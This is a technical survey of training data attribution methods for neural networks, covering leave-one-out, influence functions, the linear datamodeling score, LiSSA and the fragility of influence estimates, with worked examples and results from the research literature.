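# Data attribution methods for neural networks: influence functions, Shapley values, gradient-based methods and representational similarity compared

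## What data attribution asks and how an answer is checked

Training data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For a particular behaviour, such as labelling one photograph "dog", an attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, choose data for the next training run and estimate what a contributor's data is worth. The modern field dates from 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to neural networks. Many other methods have followed, and they often give different scores for the same model and data.

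Some of that disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things, and more computation cannot remove that part.

### The model and the three choices

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as θ. The training set contains n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each typically an input x with the right answer y. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on example z when its parameters are θ. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over the training set, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ), and θ̂ denotes the parameters at the end of training.

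Most attribution methods use derivatives of the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the vector of rates at which the loss on z changes with each parameter, and training mostly consists of small steps against the gradient, each computed on a random batch of examples. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss L and describes its curvature. A small change to the loss moves the best parameters only slightly along steeply curved directions, but much further along flat ones. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so much of the literature is about ways to avoid computing the exact matrix.

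*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits any attribution method into three decisions: what to attribute, what to attribute it to, and how.

The quantity to attribute must be a number computed from the model, f(θ). For a classifier, researchers often use the loss on a test image or the log-odds of the correct class; for a language model, the log-likelihood of a particular passage. The query is the test input, output or behaviour being explained. The choice of quantity can change which training examples matter. For example, the training photographs that make a classifier answer "dog" at all may not be the ones that make it prefer "dog" to "wolf".

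Deng and colleagues catalogue work that scores single tokens, phrases and other "concepts", whole examples, groups of examples and entire domains of text. Most methods score single examples, and the score for a group or domain is usually the sum of its examples' scores.

The families of methods define a training example's contribution differently. It can mean how the result would change if the example were removed or given slightly less weight, what the example adds on average to smaller training sets, or how it moved the parameters during the particular run that produced the model. Because these are different quantities, two methods can each compute their own exactly and still disagree.

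Papers also differ in their sign conventions. In this report, a positive score means that including the example raises the measured quantity. When that quantity is the loss on a query, a positive score means the example makes the model worse on that query.

### Taking examples away

The most direct notion of contribution is the leave-one-out effect: train on everything, train again without one example, and subtract. If θ̂(S) is the result of training on the set S, the leave-one-out effect of zᵢ is

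f(θ̂(S)) − f(θ̂(S without zᵢ)).

A small example, worked by hand, shows what this measures. The model is f(x) = θx, a line through the origin whose only parameter is its slope θ, and the loss is the squared loss ½(θx − y)². The training points are A = (1, 2), B = (1, 0) and C = (2, 2). The θ that minimizes the total loss is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is (2 + 0 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1. The query is the prediction at x = 1, which equals θ and is therefore also 1.

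At θ = 1 the line passes below A, above B and through C. The gradients of the loss on the three points are (θx − y)x = −1, +1 and 0. The second derivatives of the loss are x² = 1, 1 and 4, so the Hessian of the average loss is 2. Without A the fitted θ drops to 4/5 = 0.8, without B it rises to 6/5 = 1.2, and without C it stays at 1. The leave-one-out scores are therefore +0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C.

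People usually ask about groups of examples, such as how a publisher's articles affected a model or how it would behave without any of the documents on a topic. Measuring the effect of every possible group is infeasible because n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, so nearly everyone assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library of the same name, states this assumption explicitly for the methods the library implements. Some methods take additivity as an axiom, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). For influence functions, additivity follows from approximating the effect of reweighting the data as linear.

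In the three-point case one can check the assumption against every removal that leaves any data at all.

| Removed | Left | Prediction at x = 1 | Measured effect | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | A, C | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | B | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |
| B and C | A | 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

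C scores zero, yet removing it together with A does five times as much damage as the scores predict. C sits exactly on the line and has the largest x, so while it is present, removing A doesn't change the fit much. Duplicates cause the same problem in real training sets. If a model learns the same fact from two copies of a document, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero.

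Assuming additivity is safer when the removed examples are a small part of the data and no group of them jointly produces one effect. How badly the assumption fails for a given network has to be measured by retraining.

### Retraining is a noisy yardstick

Training in the three-point case always gives the same model, because the loss has one minimum and any sensible optimiser finds it. But training a neural network twice on identical data generally produces two different models. Deng and colleagues list the causes: random starting values for the parameters, random batches, dropout (switching off random units during training) and even the rounding of floating-point arithmetic.

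*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of training runs that differed only in random seed but whose test accuracy differed by more than a percentage point. The runs used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy across runs was 94.42%, and some seeds passed 95%. Individual predictions can vary much more than the average over a whole test set.

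Because results vary between training runs, leave-one-out needs many runs to detect a small effect. Suppose the query's value has standard deviation σ between runs, and removing one example shifts its average by δ. If one trains R models with the example and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For the shift to equal two standard errors, R must be 8σ²/δ². If σ is ten times δ, measuring the effect of one example takes 800 runs with it and 800 without. The effect of one example among n tends to shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the number of runs needed grows roughly as n².

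In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) proposed treating the leave-one-out effect as a random variable with a mean and a variance. To measure both directly, they cut their datasets down until they could retrain leaving out each example in turn. One dataset had 150 training images of handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 images from CIFAR-10. They collected 50 models trained on each full dataset and 50 more for each omitted example, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then tested whether the effect could be distinguished from noise for every pair of a training image and a test image.

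Mostly it did not. With a small convolutional network and random starting values, the p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, where a researcher would normally want less than 0.05. When all runs shared one starting point and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. Bigger models did worse. On the digits, with only the batches varying, a third layer took the average from 0.025 to 0.370, and a vision transformer took it to 0.786. (Pure noise should give p-values that average one half, so figures well above that suggest a rather conservative test. They are safer as a comparison between settings than as probabilities.)

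In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also found some pairs with a stable effect, though these were rare, and they advised researchers to trust and test attribution only on such pairs. This is sound advice for explaining a single prediction, but it is hard to apply because finding the stable pairs requires the retraining that attribution is meant to avoid.

Two years later, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) incorporated this difficulty into the definition of influence. It treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Measures of this change include mean influence, which is the shift in the average output, and variance influence, which is the change in spread from run to run. Another is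 Wasserstein influence, the distance between the two distributions, measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

Under this view, leave-one-out is, in their words, "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict concrete strength from eight inputs, then estimated the effect of removing single examples using unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the whole training run. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero when the actual outputs came from individual retrained models, but it rose as they averaged those outputs over more seeds, approaching 90% with several hundred. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement did not depend on the runs sharing a seed.

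This seems at odds with the earlier result. In the digit experiment for which Nguyen and colleagues show the full comparison, no method's average score correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. But they tested influence functions and simple gradient similarities, not unrolled differentiation, and ten initialisations may have been too few to estimate that effect accurately. The concrete network is also tiny. Still, the later result shows that a near-zero correlation with single retrainings does not prove that an attribution method has failed.

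The mean can also be the wrong quantity to measure. In a toy regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different point moved the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. To compare the measures, they drew 20 random subsets of the concrete data and of a set of handwritten digits, each missing 10% of the examples, trained 50 models on each subset, and ranked the subsets by influence. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on concrete and 54% on digits. Between mean and variance influence, the overlap was 8% and 11%, about what random rankings would give. Some of that gap may be measurement error, since 50 runs estimate a variance only to within about a fifth of its value, but error is unlikely to explain all of it.

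Averaging over runs changes the question from how a removal affects one particular model to how it affects models trained the same way on average. If a company wants to know why its deployed model said something strange, that average may be a poor guide. Holding the seed and batch order fixed makes the effect of a removal definite again, but the answer then depends on the random details of a single run. Neither target suits every purpose, and a score is hard to check if its target isn't stated.

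### The linear datamodeling score

Some checks take less computation than retraining. One can see whether the top-scoring examples seem relevant, or test whether the scores help with another task, such as finding wrong labels. Park and colleagues object that inspection is subjective, since two images that look alike need not influence each other, and that success at another task may depend on the details of that task. They proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard metric. It builds on *Datamodels* (2022), which treated a model's output on a query as a function of the subset of data used to train the model, and fitted a linear approximation to that function.

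To compute the LDS of an attribution method:

1. Fix a query and compute the method's score for every training example.
2. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all containing the same fraction α of it. Half is usual.
3. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and record the average output on the query.
4. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
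5. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs. This compares only their order: it is 1 if both rank the subsets identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.
6. Repeat for many queries and average.

According to Park and colleagues, the test requires 100 to 500 trained models, which can be reused for every query and every method under test. Training that many small image classifiers takes an afternoon on good hardware, but training that many large language models is infeasible. *Bergson* therefore also includes a substitute test on synthetic facts, which checks whether the scores can be used to retrieve the training texts that logically entail an answer.

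The LDS gives a stronger signal than leave-one-out. Two random halves of a training set differ in far more than one example, so the outputs should differ by more too. Researchers have therefore used it in settings where removing a single example has too small an effect to measure reliably. *RL-IF* (2026) studies online reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on experience that it gathers as it goes. The effect of one sample is nearly lost in the noise there, so *RL-IF* also removes 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each and compares the summed scores with the change in the agent's performance.

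Even so, noise remains a problem. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance from retraining on the same subset with the variance from changing the subset. The ratio of the first to the second, λ, was 3.43 for the median query on an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so randomness in training changed the prediction more than using a different random half of the data did. The ratio was lower for two language models that started from pretrained parameters, at 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

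With R seeds per subset, noise shrinks the ordinary (Pearson) correlation from its true value ρ to

ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

With the usual five seeds and λ = 3.43, a perfect method would score about 0.77. With one seed it would score 0.48. On the BERT task it would score 0.98 with five seeds. A score of 0.5 is therefore closer to the maximum on CIFAR-10 than on BERT, and scores are even less comparable between papers that use different numbers of seeds. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, and Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-seed score to the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also removed a smaller bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction did as well as 96 without it.

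Even after the noise is corrected, the LDS measures how well the scores order large random subsets on average, and it ignores the size of the differences between them. In the three-point example, the leave-one-out scores are +0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C. For the two-point subsets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, the predictions are 0, +0.2 and −0.2, and the fitted values are 1, 1.2 and 0.8. The order matches, so the LDS is 1. For the one-point subsets, the fitted values are 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The order matches and the LDS is again 1, although the differences between subsets are now five times larger than the scores imply.

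The overall scale of the scores therefore does not affect the LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that some common approximations to the Hessian give influence scores that rank well but are wrong by a large factor, an error the LDS cannot detect. The LDS can also miss wrong signs. All the subsets contain the same number of examples, so adding 10 to every score does not change the ranking. Scores of 10.2, 9.8 and 10 would also earn a perfect LDS, even though they wrongly imply that B raises the prediction.

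Individual scores also miss joint effects. According to *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), different functions from subsets to outputs can share the same list of individual scores, so no test of the list alone can distinguish them. For example, A, B and C would have the same scores if removing A and C together lowered the output by 0.2 instead of the actual 1. The paper proposes using a nonlinear model to predict the output for a subset directly, and testing those predictions instead of the sum of individual scores.

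The choice of α matters too, since an example that is redundant in a large training set may be indispensable in a small one. *Datamodels* reports that the most useful fraction varied from setting to setting. People also usually care about specific subsets rather than random ones. For example, someone may want to delete the ten documents most responsible for an output, and random sampling will practically never produce the subset that remains. A high LDS is therefore decent evidence that a method tracks the average effect of data on a model, but weaker evidence about the top of the list, which is the part most users read.

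### The families of methods

The families of methods differ mainly in what they use in place of retraining. Influence functions use gradients and the inverse Hessian at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing an example. Datamodels retrain the model thousands of times and fit a linear function from training subsets to outputs, while TRAK approximates such a function from randomly projected gradients of a few models. Methods such as TracIn and unrolled differentiation track how each example changed the parameters step by step during training. Shapley values average an example's marginal contribution over every order in which the data could be added. Representer points write a prediction as a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the training examples. Similarity methods rank training examples by how closely their representations or words match the query's, without estimating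 causal effects.

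## Influence functions: estimating a removal without retraining

Computing exact leave-one-out scores requires retraining the model once for every example. An influence function instead uses a derivative to measure how fast the trained model changes as one example's weight in the training loss changes. Multiplying that rate by the example's full weight estimates the effect of removing the example.

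Louis Jaeckel (1972) and Frank Hampel (1974) developed the idea in robust statistics, and for decades statisticians applied it mainly to linear models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended it to models with thousands of parameters.

### The formula

Start with the full training loss L and give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters are

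θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the trained model. Each example already has weight 1/n in L, so ε = −1/n removes z altogether. The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.
2. Write Δ for the parameter change θ̂(ε) − θ̂ and expand both gradients to first order around θ̂. This gives ∇L(θ̂) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0.
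3. The first term is zero because θ̂ minimizes L. Since Δ is roughly proportional to ε, the product ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)Δ is of order ε², small enough to drop. Solving what remains gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
4. By the chain rule, the query's value f changes by about ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Setting ε = −1/n gives the effect of removing z, and reversing the sign gives the effect of including it.

The influence score is therefore

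−(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The derivation needs a twice-differentiable loss, parameters that minimise it, and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang ensure the Hessian is invertible by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Regularised logistic regression meets all these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. For networks, Koh and Liang add damping to make the Hessian invertible, which also changes the influence estimates.

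"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017) also tests the method on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. Influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of removal. When the scores were computed from a smooth curve very close to the original loss, with the trained weights unchanged, their correlation with retraining was 0.95. This result is encouraging because many neural networks contain similar kinks.

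### The three points again

In the three-point regression, the query is the slope θ, so ∇f = 1. The Hessian is 2, n is 3, and the gradients at A, B and C are −1, +1 and 0. The influence scores for A, B and C are +1/6, −1/6 and 0, and the true leave-one-out effects are +0.2, −0.2 and 0.

All the assumptions hold here, so the gap comes entirely from the extrapolation. If A has weight w and the other points keep weight 1, the fitted slope is (2w + 4)/(w + 5), which changes with w at the rate 6/(w + 5)². That rate rises from 1/6 when A has its full weight to 0.24 when A is gone, because the data constrain the slope less as A's weight falls. The influence function uses the starting rate of 1/6 for the whole removal.

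The term dropped in step 3 would have accounted for this. The total curvature of the three losses is 6, but without A it is 5, and using 5 gives exactly 0.2. Statisticians call this version a single Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that it is exact for any quadratic loss. However, it needs a new inverse for every set of removed examples, whereas influence functions use the same inverse for all of them.

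The gap can be much larger when a group of examples is removed. Removing A and C together leaves a curvature of 1, so the true effect is +1, six times the estimate of +1/6.

When a single example is removed, the error of the estimate depends mostly on the number of parameters relative to the number of training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, n examples and d parameters, where d is well below √n. For the removal of one random example, the error in the estimated parameters is of order d^1.5/n² for influence functions and d/n² for the Newton step, ignoring logarithmic factors. The removal changes the parameters by about √d/n, so the relative error of influence functions is roughly d/n.

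That is negligible for a small model with plenty of data, but not for a large one. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions on images, sound clips and emails, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects, and the estimates became accurate only when examples far outnumbered parameters or regularisation was strong. Rescaling each score, which takes little compute, corrected most of the error. So even in a convex model, the scores can be more reliable as a ranking than as a forecast of how much a prediction will change.

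### What each factor contributes

The role of the example's gradient is easiest to see in logistic regression. With labels y = ±1, the gradient on an example is −p·y·x, where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. If the model classifies an image correctly with 99.9% confidence, p is 0.001 and the image has almost no influence. For a badly misclassified image, p is close to 1.

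The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training data limit the change in the parameters. The parameters move less in steep directions, where moving them would raise the loss on many other examples.

Koh and Liang checked that both factors matter by leaving out each in turn, on a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Without p, many images that the model already fitted well seemed influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the harmful images were actually 7s. This error arose because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is never negative either.

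For language models, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, suggest that the steep directions carry what most text has in common, such as sentence structure, and the flat ones carry more specific content. The inverse Hessian gives the steep directions less weight, which they compare to text search giving common words less weight than rare ones. They tested this on a language model of 1.3 billion parameters by measuring similarity among ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike when the inverse Hessian was included than when raw gradients were compared, so paraphrases stood out better. The result fits the explanation, but the test used only twenty sentences.

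### Computing the scores

Forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a large network. But the score requires only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, and some methods compute this product without forming H.

The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of a vector v. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter showed how to compute this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute that example's gradient.

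H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. One way to find it is the conjugate gradient method, which uses a sequence of Hessian-vector products. The method reaches the exact answer in p steps, and a good approximation often takes far fewer, but every step requires a pass over the whole training set.

The alternative is a stochastic method called LiSSA, which uses the matrix form of a geometric series:

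H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

LiSSA computes this by starting from r = v and repeatedly replacing r with v + (I − H)r. At each step it estimates H from a single random example or a small batch, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. The series converges if the eigenvalues of H, the curvatures along its principal directions, lie between 0 and 1, so one may have to scale the loss down first. In the three-point case H is 2, and with v = 1 the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Dividing the loss by four makes H equal to 0.5, and the sums 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approach 2. Dividing that limit by four gives 0.5, the inverse of the original H.

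The choice of vector saves even more work. Koh and Liang solve once for s = H⁻¹∇f(θ̂), which depends on the query but not on which training example is being scored. Each example's score is then −(1/n) times the inner product of s with that example's gradient, so scoring a thousand examples takes one solve instead of a thousand. To study one training example's effect on many queries, one can instead apply H⁻¹ to that example's gradient once and reuse the result.

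Even so, each query can take a lot of computation. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied LiSSA to BERT with eight of twelve layers frozen. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one query took about ten minutes on a single graphics card, so a thousand queries would take about a week. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, and *HyperINF* (2024) cites work that questions whether LiSSA converges reliably.

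Klochkov and Liu attribute much of the trouble to badly chosen settings. LiSSA is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimizes, and it can fail to converge if the batches are too small, even though each step is correct on average. They derive the step size from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and the minimum batch size from the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. With fairly heavy damping, they recommend at least 100 images per step and 150 steps for an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and 200 tokens per step and 2,000 steps for a language model with 7 billion.

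### The original tests

Koh and Liang first compared influence estimates with retraining on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained the model with each one removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA's estimates were also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than the number of training images.

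"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" then tests a convolutional network that violates the method's assumptions. The network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on 10% of MNIST, which made repeated retraining practical. After 500,000 training steps it still hadn't converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so the calculation included damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86.

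This result made influence functions look promising for deep learning, but the test was fairly easy. The network was tiny even for 2017, and Koh and Liang measured the effect of each removal by continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which avoids the noise from new random starting values. The 0.86 correlation is decent evidence about how a given network responds when training continues without an example, but much weaker evidence about retraining from scratch.

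Han and colleagues retrained BERT with five random seeds, removing a tenth of the training data at a time. Removing the examples with the most positive scores lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by an average of 6.0% on a sentiment task and 11.6% on a task about whether one sentence implies another. Random removals lowered it by 1.7% on the first task and raised it by 0.1% on the second. Removing the most negative examples raised it by only 0.2% on sentiment and a modest 2.0% on implication. The scores clearly contained information about large groups, but this doesn't show that any individual score was accurate.

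Koh and Liang also tested whether influence scores could identify a known cause of errors. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But for a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it.

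Influence functions can also predict the effect of changing a training example instead of removing it. Koh and Liang used them to alter training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier of dogs and fish would fail on a chosen test image. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they altered one of the 1,800 training images and retrained, which flipped 335 of the predictions. Altering ten training images per test image flipped all but one. They retrained only the top layer of the classifier, so this too was a nearly convex problem.

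### Self-influence and wrong labels

Self-influence is the size of an example's influence on its own loss, (1/n) ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), so computing it requires no test data. It estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were left out of training. In the regression, it is 1/6 (about 0.17) for A and B and 0 for C. Removing A actually raises the loss on A by 0.22.

A high self-influence means the model fits the example mainly because it trained on it, as one would expect if the label were wrong. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails, after flipping the spam label on a random 10%. In 40 repetitions, they simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting any flipped labels. This found the errors faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

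The method still works reasonably well on simple data. *f-INE* (2025), which proposes an influence measure that accounts for training randomness, repeated the test on MNIST with 20% of labels flipped. When examples were ranked by self-influence, the new measure found on average 3.8% more of the wrong labels than influence functions did and 13.9% more than TRAK. It performed almost the same as TracIn. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) instead scored training examples by their average influence on test examples that the model got wrong. Most flipped MNIST labels received high harmfulness scores, and flipped labels in a collection of chest X-rays also tended to score higher than correct ones. This approach requires a test set with trustworthy labels.

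Randomly flipped labels may be easier to find than real labelling mistakes. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that where data are sparse, it is hard to tell a wrong label from a rare but correct example, and rare examples can be the ones a model most needs. A model may be able to fit both only by memorising them, so both can have high self-influence. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses self-influence to look for correctly labelled examples that contradict a misleading pattern in the rest of the data. Self-influence is therefore a poor basis for deleting examples automatically, though it is a good way to decide which ones a person should check first.

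### The pull towards outliers

The same sensitivity to unusual examples is a drawback for explaining predictions. An outlier with a large gradient moves the parameters so far that it affects almost every query, so it can rank as the most influential example even for queries it has little to do with.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. For 10,000 MNIST test images and a logistic regression, they found the training image with the most positive influence on each prediction. Only 2,704 different training images appeared, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17, which means it misclassified most of them. In another case, a network correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, and the top training examples were Russian names it had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai.

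Their remedy, RelatIF, changes the question. It looks for the example with the most effect on the query when each may move the model only by the same small amount. Since reweighting z moves the parameters in proportion to the length of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂), this amounts to dividing the influence score by that length. A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses and divides by the square root of self-influence. Both replace a projection with a cosine, so the direction of an example's effect counts but its size doesn't. (The three-point model has only one parameter and hence only two directions. A and B get +1 and −1 up to a constant, and C's score is undefined because its gradient is zero.)

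The second version raised the number of different top images on MNIST to 8,776 and their average probability to 0.94. For the name Vasyukov, RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Haryukov and other names ending in "kov".

Barshan and colleagues also retrained without the top example for each of 100 test images. The loss on the test image changed by 0.0106 on average when plain influence chose the example and by about 0.0085 when RelatIF did, a difference within the margin of error. The side effects on the rest of the training set were around a tenth as large with RelatIF. So the normalised scores pick examples that are more specific to the test image, though perhaps with a slightly smaller effect on it, and they no longer estimate what a removal would do. Someone debugging a model may well prefer the outliers that plain influence picks.

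Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, studied examples that score too low. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, with and without 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes. The added zeros clearly caused these predictions, yet influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential examples for a new zero.

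The 150 zeros were easy to learn and all provided the same information, so by the end of training the loss on each was tiny. For common losses, a lower loss means a smaller gradient with respect to the network's output, which shrinks the influence score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Their correction divides each training gradient by its length before multiplying by the inverse Hessian. Unlike RelatIF, it needs no extra solve for each training example. With this correction, the five top-ranked examples were consistently zeros.

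The correction also helped on ordinary photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the few per cent of training examples ranked highest for a query, retrained, and counted how often the new networks got the query wrong. Networks retrained after removals based on renormalised scores got it wrong at least as often as those based on plain scores, at every fraction removed. Plain influence did slightly better in the RelatIF test, but the two results are compatible because that test removed one example at a time, which hides the joint effect of near-duplicates.

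## Why influence functions disagree with retraining

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from one small network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on many others and usually found much weaker agreement. Later work attributed part of the disagreement to using retraining as the benchmark, because influence functions describe a small adjustment to a finished model, while retraining can produce quite a different model.

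### The charge of fragility

Basu and colleagues first trained networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, using Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. To measure an example's true effect, they removed it and continued training from the trained parameters. They then took the test flower with the highest loss and compared the measured and estimated rankings of the most influential sixth of the training set.

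In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also made the estimates worse, and the estimated parameter changes became especially poor beyond five layers. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic approximation made only a small difference, so numerical error wasn't the main cause.

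For larger networks they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed each of the 40 top-scoring training images in turn. With weight decay, the Pearson correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
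| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Each correlation is calculated from one test image and 40 removals, so the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.16. Small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 0.95 to 0.24 is far too large for that. Weight decay also did not consistently improve the correlations. Without it, LeNet's correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image fell from 0.81 to 0.19, while VGG13's rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

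Even on the small convolutional network that Koh and Liang had used, influence estimates were less reliable than their result suggested. The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by retraining ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and the estimates were much worse for training images with typical influence scores than for those with the highest scores.

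On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. That result is hard to interpret because the effect of continued training can easily obscure the effect of removing one photograph. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs with every photograph included, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679.

### Five sources of disagreement

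Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the correlations with retraining were poor, but argued that most of the discrepancy wasn't estimation error. They split it into five parts:

1. **Warm start.** An influence function describes parameters near θ̂, so it resembles continued training from θ̂ more than training from scratch. With a strictly convex loss both lead to the same minimum. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.
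2. **Proximity.** Damping replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, which holds the parameters near their current values.
3. **Non-convergence.** People usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. If training then resumes without an example, much of the change comes from the extra training.
4. **Linearisation.** The influence function extrapolates along a straight line from the current parameters.
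5. **Solver.** LiSSA and conjugate gradients compute the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence terms "gaps" because each is a difference between two well-defined quantities. They use "error" only for the linearisation and solver terms.

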